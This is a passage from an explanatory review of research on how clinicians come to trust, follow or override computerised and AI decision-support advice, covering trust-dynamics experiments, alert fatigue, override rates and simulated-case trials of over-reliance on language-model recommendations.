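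In other experiments, participants rate their trust after every piece of advice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 adults with an average age of 23 tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, helped by an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They chose a picture, saw the aid's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after wrong advice, depending on what the participant had chosen. After 40 trials, average trust followed the order of the aids' reliability, at 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

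Yang and colleagues present the larger falls as evidence that failures weigh more than successes. The falls are about what a plain count would give, however. Someone who started at 1 and 1 and counted every suggestion from an aid that was right 80% of the time would, on average over 40 trials, raise the estimate by about 2 points after a success and lower it by about 5 after a failure. (This comparison is an original calculation, and it treats a trust rating as if it were an estimate of reliability, which may not be how participants used the scale.)

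A clearer sign that participants were not just counting errors was that they lost less trust when an error did no harm. Among those whose first choice was correct, trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led them to a wrong final answer, but by 3.7 when they kept their choice, though the advice was equally bad in both cases. A doctor who overrides a wrong alert and sees the patient do well might similarly judge the software too kindly.

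Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted the running count to model each person's trust. Each success adds a weight wₛ to the success count a, and each failure adds a weight w_f to the failure count b. The weights and starting counts differ from person to person. They fitted the model to trust ratings from 39 people, also not clinicians, who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones. For most participants, w_f was larger than wₛ, which suggests that a failure counted for more than a success.

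If so, experience will make trust steady without making it accurate. With a machine of reliability r, the model's trust settles at r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f), where wₛ and w_f are the weights given to each success and failure. With the weights Guo and Yang use as an illustration, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a machine that is right 80% of the time would settle at about 62% and would not rise with more trials.

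The model predicted ratings with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, better than two earlier models, although it also used some of each person's own ratings. It did not fit some participants whose trust kept swinging, or four people who reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang also assume that reliability stays constant and that the outcome is known immediately, so the model leaves out most of what slows clinicians' learning.

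*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest of these experiments to clinical work. Fifty licensed American pharmacists checked photographs of pills against prescriptions, in two blocks of 100 with AI help and immediate feedback. The researchers chose images that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to about 79%. Trust moved by an average of 3.0 points after the AI was right and 15.8 after it was wrong. These changes shrank with experience, as they would if the pharmacists had kept a plain count of the AI's right and wrong judgements, but they were much too big for that. Over 100 trials, a count that started with one of each would give average changes of about 1.1 and 2.6 points, so the pharmacists behaved as though they were judging the AI on the last few cases.

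In one of the two blocks, the AI appeared only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision, much like an interruptive alert. By Kim and colleagues' counts, fewer than one in five of these interruptions were correct, although the AI was right about four-fifths of the time overall. The pharmacists were usually right, so a disagreement usually meant that the AI was wrong. Trust fell most, by 18 points, when the AI objected after a pharmacist had correctly accepted a drug. It fell by 16 points after the same kind of error when the AI's opinion had been visible from the start, so the interruption itself may have added only a little.

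*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which trust dropped sharply after errors even though the system was performing within expected bounds. If a tool is right 80% of the time, about half of its users will see at least one error in their first three alerts.

### First impressions

If people judged reliability only by counting right and wrong alerts, the order of the alerts would make no difference. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether order matters to people. They showed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a computer's label, to novices and to people with at least a year of university entomology. They analysed results from 111 participants. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half of each group saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong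 ones first.

Novices trusted the system whether they saw its correct labels or its errors first, and they overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they could not spot the errors. Among the entomologists, those who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. The 27 who saw the errors first began with low trust, which mostly stayed low. Only 8 of them said that their trust had grown, and 11 said that they had never trusted the system. One noticed that it had improved but wrote that "by then I distrusted" its outputs. The two groups of entomologists also gave different estimates of the system's accuracy, despite having seen the same 40 labels.

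Doctors resemble the entomologists more than the novices, since they can recognise many bad alerts. If they react as the entomologists did, a hospital that switches on a poorly tuned alert and improves it a month later may gain little trust from the improvement. A good start can also lead to errors. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) summarises another experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it.

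Neither experiment tested clinicians, and the insect study used an extreme, all-or-nothing order. Evidence from nurses and physicians is less consistent. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), trust fell across 21 simulated cases in one series but not in the other.

### What can replace personal experience

A doctor who sees one alert a week may need two years to collect 96, but 20 such doctors can collect them in five weeks, so the obvious remedy for slow learning is to pool their results. Silent running does this before launch and avoids some of the problems described above, because reviewers can check every hidden alert, including those a busy doctor would have dismissed, and none of the alerts has affected a patient's treatment. Reviewers can also check a sample of patients without alerts, which is the only practical way to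 learn about cases the system missed.

Suppose that reviewers check 96 hidden alerts, find 48 correct and publish the result to the staff. A doctor who accepts the report can start from counts of 49 correct and 49 false alerts instead of 1 and 1. After three false alerts on the first morning, that doctor's estimate falls from 50% to 49%, while a doctor without the report would fall to 20%. The report has to be local, because accuracy can vary so much between hospitals, and it has to cover the software version in use. It gives only an average, so the doctor still has to learn which patients the software handles badly.

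Clinicians seem to draw on outside evidence as well as their own experience. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* is based on interviews with 20 clinicians at a community hospital that had used TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis warning system, for 6 to 11 months when the study began. They described building trust through their own experience, validation and the endorsement of experts. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, also mentions direct experience and external validation studies.

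Colleagues can pass on experience more informally. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and robots, borrows from the reputation systems of online markets, where a buyer can learn about a seller without having dealt with them. A colleague's opinion should be weighted by the number of alerts it is based on, but a doctor rarely knows that number. Colleagues are also more likely to talk about a spectacular error than a month of correct warnings. And several colleagues may be describing the same alert, which should count only once.

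Some hospitals assign a few people to monitor the alerts. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes Sepsis Watch, a system in which rapid response nurses monitor the output and pass their assessment to the emergency physicians. Each nurse sees far more alerts than any one physician and can learn much sooner how often they are right. The physician then has to judge how reliable the nurse is, which may be easier because the nurse can answer questions.

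## What decades of rule-based reminders showed about automatic advice

Some of the earliest automatic recommendations came on paper. Each evening in the 1970s, a computer in Indianapolis applied fixed rules to the records of the next day's patients and printed reminders. Staff attached these to the front of the patients' charts, as Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) recount in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*. If a patient was taking a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water and can deplete its potassium, the computer printed a reminder for the physician to check the potassium level in the blood.

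McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, tested rule-based reminders in an outpatient clinic. According to a later commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, one group of residents (physicians still in specialist training) received reminders for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. The physicians acted on 51% of 327 events with a reminder and 22% of 385 events without one, or roughly one extra action for every three or four reminders.

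First-year and third-year residents responded about equally to the reminders. McDonald concluded that many of the errors came from "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than from faults that training could correct. Whether physicians got the reminders in the first or second period also made no significant difference. If the reminders had taught physicians to spot such events on their own, those who got them first should have done better in their later months without them. The reminders seem to have worked as a memory aid only while they kept coming, although a trial of this size could have missed a small lasting effect.

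The physicians also seem to have needed little persuading. In *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), reminders again raised the response rate, but adding references to the medical literature did not raise it further. The researchers kept reprints of the cited articles nearby, but the references did not prompt the physicians to read any.

This limits what we can learn about AI from the early trials. A physician who reads that a potassium test is overdue can confirm it by looking at the chart, and probably agreed with the rule already. Accepting the clot warning takes more trust, because the family doctor has reached a different conclusion and cannot check the software's estimate at a glance. McDonald's result should carry over to AI when a busy clinician has forgotten or overlooked something, but it is weak evidence about what clinicians do when they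 disagree with the advice.

### Automatic and requested advice compared

McDonald compared automatic advice with no advice. Two reviews published in 2005 compared the success rates of automatic systems and systems that clinicians must open themselves.

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials, 97 of which measured what practitioners did. A trial counted as a success if at least half of the measured outcomes improved significantly. Systems that prompted users automatically succeeded in 44 of 60 trials (73%), and systems that users had to start succeeded in 17 of 36 (47%). *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials, including some of advice prepared without a computer. Advice succeeded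 in 75% of cases where it came automatically and in none where clinicians had to seek it out.

Both reviews found that automatic advice succeeded more often than requested advice. But their success rates for requested advice, 47% and zero, are so different that the results must depend a good deal on which trials the reviewers included and how they classified them.

Roshanov and colleagues later analysed 162 randomised trials and found that whether advice was automatic did not predict success. They had chosen six main features to test in advance, and they criticise Kawamoto and colleagues for testing 15 features on 71 comparisons, only 23 of which were failures. By a common rule of thumb of ten failures per feature, a reliable test of 15 features would have needed about 460 studies. The two reviews' findings also conflict on advice built into the electronic record or ordering system. Kawamoto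 and colleagues found that it succeeded more often than advice from stand-alone systems. Roshanov and colleagues found that it succeeded less often, and suspect that a prompt loses its effect when it appears among many others.

None of these reviews can show that automatic delivery itself made the difference. The trials they pooled mostly randomized clinicians or patients to receive advice or not. None randomized whether the advice came automatically or on request, so the automatic systems may have differed from the others in many other ways.

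One such difference could be the task. In Garg and colleagues' review, 76% of reminder systems for preventive care succeeded, but only 40% of diagnostic systems did. If four-fifths of the automatic systems had been reminders and one-fifth diagnostic, with the proportions reversed for the requested systems, the success rates would have been 69% and 47% even if the trigger had no effect. Those rates are close to what the review found. The real mix cannot have been that uneven, since only 10 of the trials tested diagnostic systems. Garg and colleagues also found no significant link between the type of system and success. Still, several smaller imbalances could together produce a similar gap.

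Success depended even more on who ran the trial than on whether the advice appeared automatically. Trials run by a system's own developers succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 28% for trials run by outsiders. Developers may know best how to fit their software into the clinic, or they may be slower to publish failures. If the developers who tested their own systems also tended to build automatic ones, some of the apparent benefit of automatic advice is due to who ran the trials.

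### Trials that changed only the trigger

The better test is to give some clinicians a system that advises them automatically and others the same system only on request. Van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues (2008) did this with Dutch general practitioners in *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment*. The software advised on screening for and treating unhealthy levels of cholesterol and other fats in the blood. The trial included 38 practices, 77 doctors and 87,886 patients, according to De Jonghe's appraisal, *Aide électronique à la décision médicale*.

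Doctors with the on-demand version treated 40% of the patients who needed it, and doctors with no software treated 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The version with alerts significantly improved both screening and treatment. However, *CholGate*, van Wyk's 2006 thesis on the same software, reports that both versions greatly improved screening.

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) covers 66 studies that compared decision support with and without a particular feature. Switching from on-demand to automatic advice produced a "large" improvement, defined as 20 percentage points or more, in how often clinicians followed recommended practice. This is better evidence than the 2005 reviews provide, and it makes it likely that automatic delivery itself has an effect. But the 66 studies were spread over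 14 comparisons, 43 had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers rated their certainty as low to moderate for every feature.

Most of a gain this size could come from more clinicians seeing the advice, so it does not show that they find automatic advice more convincing. The junior doctors in the Isabel trial hardly ever opened the program, so even perfect advice could not have changed their average performance much. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, likewise name low uptake as a possible reason why decision support so often fails.

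Changing what clinicians do has also proved easier than improving patients' health. In Garg and colleagues' review, 52 trials measured patient outcomes and only 7 found an improvement, though most of the 52 were too small to detect one. None of the features that Van de Velde and colleagues examined made much difference to patients. A more recent meta-analysis of 108 studies, summarised in SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, found small to moderate improvements in care and small changes in patients' health.

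### Making clinicians explain an override

In Roshanov and colleagues' analysis, the feature most strongly linked to success was requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice. Systems with this feature had 11 times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 64, so the size of the effect is close to unknown. Kawamoto and colleagues had found a similar link. Van de Velde and colleagues, however, found that requiring clinicians to respond to the advice made little or no difference in direct comparisons, though they had very few such trials.

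One problem with requiring clinicians to give reasons for rejecting advice is that rejecting it becomes more work than accepting it, even when the advice is wrong. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial in which such a requirement went wrong. An alert warned prescribers against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. They could override it only by confirming that the patient had one specific kind of pneumonia or by contacting the pharmacist. In the control group, pharmacists phoned the prescribers with the same warning.

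Prescribers abandoned the order 57% of the time with the alert and 13% of the time with the phone call, making this one of the more successful alerts on record by acceptance alone. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

### Overrides of drug-safety warnings

Clinicians override most drug-safety warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a range of 49% to 96% for the share of alerts overridden. At the health centres they studied in and around New York City, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and physicians accepted 0.2%. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow such advice more readily because they have less training in pharmacology.

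Much of this happens because the warnings are irrelevant, according to *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision* (2008). A fixed rule can flag an interaction between two drugs even if the patient has taken both for years. AI that reads more of the record should raise fewer such warnings, though it will still miss anything that nobody wrote down.

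In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, 96% of overrides were appropriate, but clinicians still overrode more than half of the warnings that deserved a response. Such figures are scarce. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found that 10 reported override rates but only 3 reported how many overrides were appropriate.

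Ray and colleagues also cite a study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate to find problems would have looked first at the wrong type. Ray and colleagues add that such differences are evidence against alert fatigue as the explanation, since tired clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at about the same rate. Clinicians who dismiss one type too readily may be misjudging how serious it is, and fewer alerts would not correct that.

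### Does exposure wear acceptance down?

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a research trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, the interval given in Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. At that pace, a response rate of 50% would fall to a little over 30% by the end of the study, and the actual rate at the end was between 30% and 40%.

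After eight months, the physicians were still answering about a third of the alerts. But Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that the number of patients they referred to the trial fell faster than their response rate. Some of them seem to have kept answering the alerts but acted on them less.

Repetition is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Physicians may have at first expected too much of the alert and then learned how often it found a suitable patient, in which case the running count from the previous section would also produce a decline. Or the alerts may have become less useful because the most suitable patients had already joined the trial or refused.

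Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two kinds of alert fatigue. In the first, clinicians have too much information to sort through. In the second, they grow used to a particular alert and stop noticing it. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug warnings. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

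Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would therefore accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Repeats made up about a quarter of all reminders and a third of drug warnings. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference to acceptance, so general busyness does not seem to be the cause.

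The second version had little support. Only six new reminders had run long enough to analyse, and only one showed an early peak followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the gradual decline that Embi and Leonard reported, although six reminders are too few to be sure.

The effect of repeats can also be interpreted in more than one way. When clinicians overrode a drug warning once, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Fatigue could explain this, but a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together also has no reason to change that decision at the next renewal. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. They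 also compared clinicians with one another instead of experimentally varying the number of reminders. Contrary to the fatigue explanation, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders. Two earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

Exposure alone can probably lower acceptance, at least when many alerts compete within one visit. A doctor may act on an alert less often even when its accuracy and the doctor's opinion of it haven't changed. A fall in acceptance is therefore poor evidence that clinicians have lost trust in a system or that the system has got worse. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. Neither Embi and Leonard nor Ancker and colleagues measured this.

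This part of the history should apply to AI with little change, because it depends on how many messages clinicians receive, not how software produces them. Machine-learning warnings also appear alongside the older rule-based reminders. If Ancker and colleagues' estimate holds, clinicians who already see three reminders per visit will pay less attention to an accurate new alert, and adding it will reduce their attention to the other three.

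For *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), researchers surveyed physicians and then removed two kinds of non-critical warning, about 13,000 a month. In the survey, 76% of physicians called alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by them and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. Prescribing did not change significantly after the removal, which suggests that the removed warnings had very little effect.

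At a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues mention, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. The rate could have fallen even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the alerts that remained. If they override 93 of 100 alerts and 50 of those 93 are removed, they override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and still accept the same seven.

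## Experiments with simulated cases: do clinicians tell good advice from bad?

Hospital logs show whether clinicians accepted an alert but rarely whether the alert was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by using simulated cases. They describe an invented patient, or pick a scan whose correct reading they know, and attach advice they have deliberately made right or wrong, and a clinician then decides what to do. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count over-reliance and under-reliance separately and fill in all four outcomes, as in the earlier table of clinicians A and B.

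### Nurses and physicians judging 21 cases

Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short primary care cases, each with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was right. They gained 10 points for a correct response and lost 10 for a mistake.

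| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 568 (84%) | 112 (16%) | 680 |
| Wrong advice | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) | 748 |

Participants responded correctly 942 times out of 1,428, or 66% of the time. They would have scored 48% by accepting all the advice and 52% by rejecting it all, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. If the system had been better, with 80% of its advice right, and participants had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would have responded correctly 77% of the time. That is slightly less than the 80% they would have scored by accepting all the advice without reading it.

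Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 of their responses are missing, mostly or entirely because time ran out. Choudhury and colleagues counted these missing responses as rejections. Among the remaining responses, participants accepted 52% of the wrong advice and rejected 13% of the right advice.

On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong advice 0.77 points less than right advice, and they gave these ratings before learning the correct answer. They seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong recommendations, yet they accepted half of them. The averages can't show whether the same people who doubted a recommendation also accepted it. They do show that clinicians won't necessarily reject bad advice just because a survey finds they trust it less.

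Feedback after every case did not obviously help. Both series of cases opened with four right recommendations followed by a wrong one, which 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted. Participants accepted 51% of the ten later wrong recommendations, though these may have been harder to spot. The fall in trust described earlier occurred in only one of the two series, where it was more than a point; the average across both was about half a point. The series also differed in their cases, order and time limits. By the end, the running count described earlier would have put the system's reliability at 48%, too low to justify accepting a recommendation without some other reason to believe it.

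The 50% figure is not a reliable estimate for physicians. Nurses do not usually make diagnoses in primary care, and nobody checked the participants' credentials. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and only one physician reviewed them.

### How many of the errors does the advice cause?

Choudhury and colleagues had no group working without advice, so they could not tell whether clinicians who gave the same wrong answer as the AI had followed it or would have given that answer anyway.

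*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. A second AI system followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses without the doctor asking. In 120 of the consultations, the system ran with its output hidden, much like silent running in a hospital.

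When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) where the doctor could not. Most of this apparent over-reliance would probably have happened without the AI, because cases that mislead the software often mislead doctors too. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

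The suggestions also helped doctors find the right diagnosis. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment these included the right one in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62% of those without. Doctors could not use reference works in either condition, which makes the AI look more useful than it would in a real clinic. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

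Accuracy rose most in the hardest cases, by 44 points, and fell by 8 points in the easiest. But the researchers ranked the cases by how often the unaided doctors got them right. A case that those doctors happened to get wrong would look hard, and accuracy on it would then seem to improve with AI, so the true differences are probably smaller.

Most experiments lack this kind of comparison. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

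The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. The other physicians rated advice similarly under both labels. In a later experiment with the same two labels, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated the AI advice higher than the human advice. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it is unclear whether their higher opinion of AI would have made them easier to mislead.

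Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice. They call these physicians "susceptible". But each physician received wrong advice only twice, so many would have been wrong both times by chance. The radiologists were wrong on about half of the cases with wrong advice. If those errors had fallen at random, about 25% of radiologists would have been wrong both times. The same calculation gives about 39% for the other physicians. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that some physicians are consistently easier to mislead than others.

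An experiment with mammograms also suggests that expertise helps clinicians tell good advice from bad. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Even they did far worse with bad advice, although the opening run of correct suggestions may have made them more trusting.

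### Physicians with training in AI

Training in the weaknesses of language models does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

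For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap combines the harm done by the errors with the loss of the correct advice they replaced. A hospital deciding whether to switch on such a system would also need to know how the physicians would have done without advice. A successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a remedy with 72 physicians.

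### When clinicians should simply follow the AI

Clinicians who weigh each recommendation do not always do better than those who accept them all. Whether they do depends on how good the AI is compared with the clinicians.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when only the model was right, and kept their own 65% of the time when only they were right.

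These two rates are more informative than an overall acceptance rate because they leave out the cases where physician and model already agreed. The model was right in 171 of these disagreements and the physician in only 48, so physicians had more chances to gain by switching than to lose by it, even though the two rates look well balanced. Calculated from the published counts, the model's accuracy was 87.5%, so physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had always taken its answer.

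Physicians relied heavily on the sources. They adopted the model's correct answers 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported the answer, and 34% of the time when they saw no support. But they also gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one, and in only 2 of 25 cases when none did. The researchers did not vary the sources at random, so part of these differences could arise because physicians who already find an answer convincing are more likely to see support for it in the sources.

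An experiment on treating complicated sepsis had the opposite result. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians each read up to six difficult cases and chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each patient. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible combination. The advice came from an existing AI system that had done well on past patients overall but worse on complex ones.

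Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56% of decisions. They would have done so in only 32% if they had always followed the recommendation, so using their own judgement clearly helped. It is less clear whether the advice helped, because physicians working unaided chose optimally 47% of the time, and the difference between 47% and 56% was not statistically significant.

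Few of these physicians simply accepted or rejected the advice. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they could not see it, and this increase was not reliably smaller when the advice was poor. But they were selective about choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drugs with slightly more fluid. They did this much less often than unaided physicians when the advice was good, and apparently somewhat more often when it was poor. When the advice was poor, a neighbouring treatment was also far more likely to be optimal than one further from the recommendation. These adjusted treatments would all appear as overrides in a hospital log that records only "accepted" or "overridden", even if the advice had led the physician to a better choice.

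Another group saw only a list of treatments to avoid, which is closer to a drug-safety warning. They chose optimally in 43% of decisions, significantly less often than the group with a recommendation. Lists that wrongly warned against good treatments steered physicians away from them. Physicians chose the listed treatments in 4% of decisions, compared with 16% when they had no advice.

### Ranking an answer first is not the same as accepting it

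Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied whether physicians trust an AI more when they can watch it work. An agentic AI uses tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator as it works, and the physicians could see each step. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases that included medical images and ranked the three answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them.

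Yan and colleagues report over-reliance on the agentic model in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong (49 of about 205), meaning that a physician ranked its wrong answer first. But physicians had to rank one of the three answers first, even if all three were wrong and they would have used none. The figure therefore does not measure how often physicians accept wrong advice, and it is not comparable with the 50% in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment.

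The ranking also distorts the figures for under-reliance. Yan and colleagues count a right answer as distrusted whenever a physician ranked it second or third. By this measure, physicians distrusted 53% of the right answers from the model without tools and under 5% of those from the agentic model. But physicians may have ranked some of the 53% second because the agentic model's answer was equally correct and they placed it first.

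Still, the physicians could often recognise a good answer. They ranked the agentic model first in about 105 of the 110 cases where it was right, a much higher rate than when it was wrong. They were less discerning about its reasoning, which they preferred to that of the version without tools in 265 cases. As the model was right in only 110 cases, at least 155 of the preferred explanations ended in a wrong answer. The other model's reasoning may have been worse in those cases, but a physician who is drawn to the better explanation can still end up with a wrong diagnosis. (The models date from June 2025 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to newer ones.)

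### Advice before or after the clinician has decided

Gaube and colleagues suggested that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance, and called for research comparing this with showing it automatically. None of these experiments compares the two. Physicians in the Pakistani trial could choose whether to look at the advice, and errors in it still misled them, but no group received the same advice automatically.

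The nearest substitute is to vary when the advice appears. A clinician who sees the advice together with the case has not yet settled on an answer, while one who sees it after reaching one is more like the family doctor who has already entered "chest infection" when the clot warning appears.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the flags and could revise. The early group reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, and the late group 65%. The late group revised only 70 of its 10,560 provisional judgements. Even where their answer differed from the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time.

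Radiologists who saw the AI's advice early followed it more often than those who saw it late, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed findings on which experts usually agree, because the correct answer is most certain for these. When the AI was right about them, the early group was correct 96% of the time and the late group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the early group was correct 62% of the time and the late group 66%. Showing the advice later therefore seems to reduce over-reliance somewhat but increase under-reliance, although differences this small are uncertain with 19 participants.

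It is unclear whether the trade was worthwhile. Overall accuracy was 91% with early advice and 90% with late advice, while the AI alone reached 94%. The late group also found the AI less useful and was no faster. For findings that needed urgent care, however, radiologists in the two groups agreed with the AI's flags about equally often (67% and 65%). They may have looked more carefully when more was at stake, but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results.

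Physicians in another trial were much more willing to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which compared their reasoning with its own.

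The physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who had it from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than 82%, but they scored 9 percentage points higher on the part covering the final diagnosis and next steps. That part of the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians who answered first saw the AI's analysis.

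Late advice can therefore change clinicians' minds, as it did with Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists. One likely reason is the form of the advice. The veterinary radiologists saw a flag and a percentage for each of 33 findings, whereas the physicians in the other two experiments could read arguments or sources about a single case. Everett and colleagues' physicians also had to enter their answers into the AI themselves and then keep or revise them, whereas an unrequested alert simply appears on the screen. If the form does matter, a clot warning that mentions the recent knee operation should be more likely to change a clinician's mind than one that gives only a risk score.

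Everett and colleagues also found that late advice may not be independent of the physician's opinion. They had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But in a small sample, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. Software that reads a saved note may be similarly influenced by the diagnosis in it, and so fail to warn the doctors who most need a warning.

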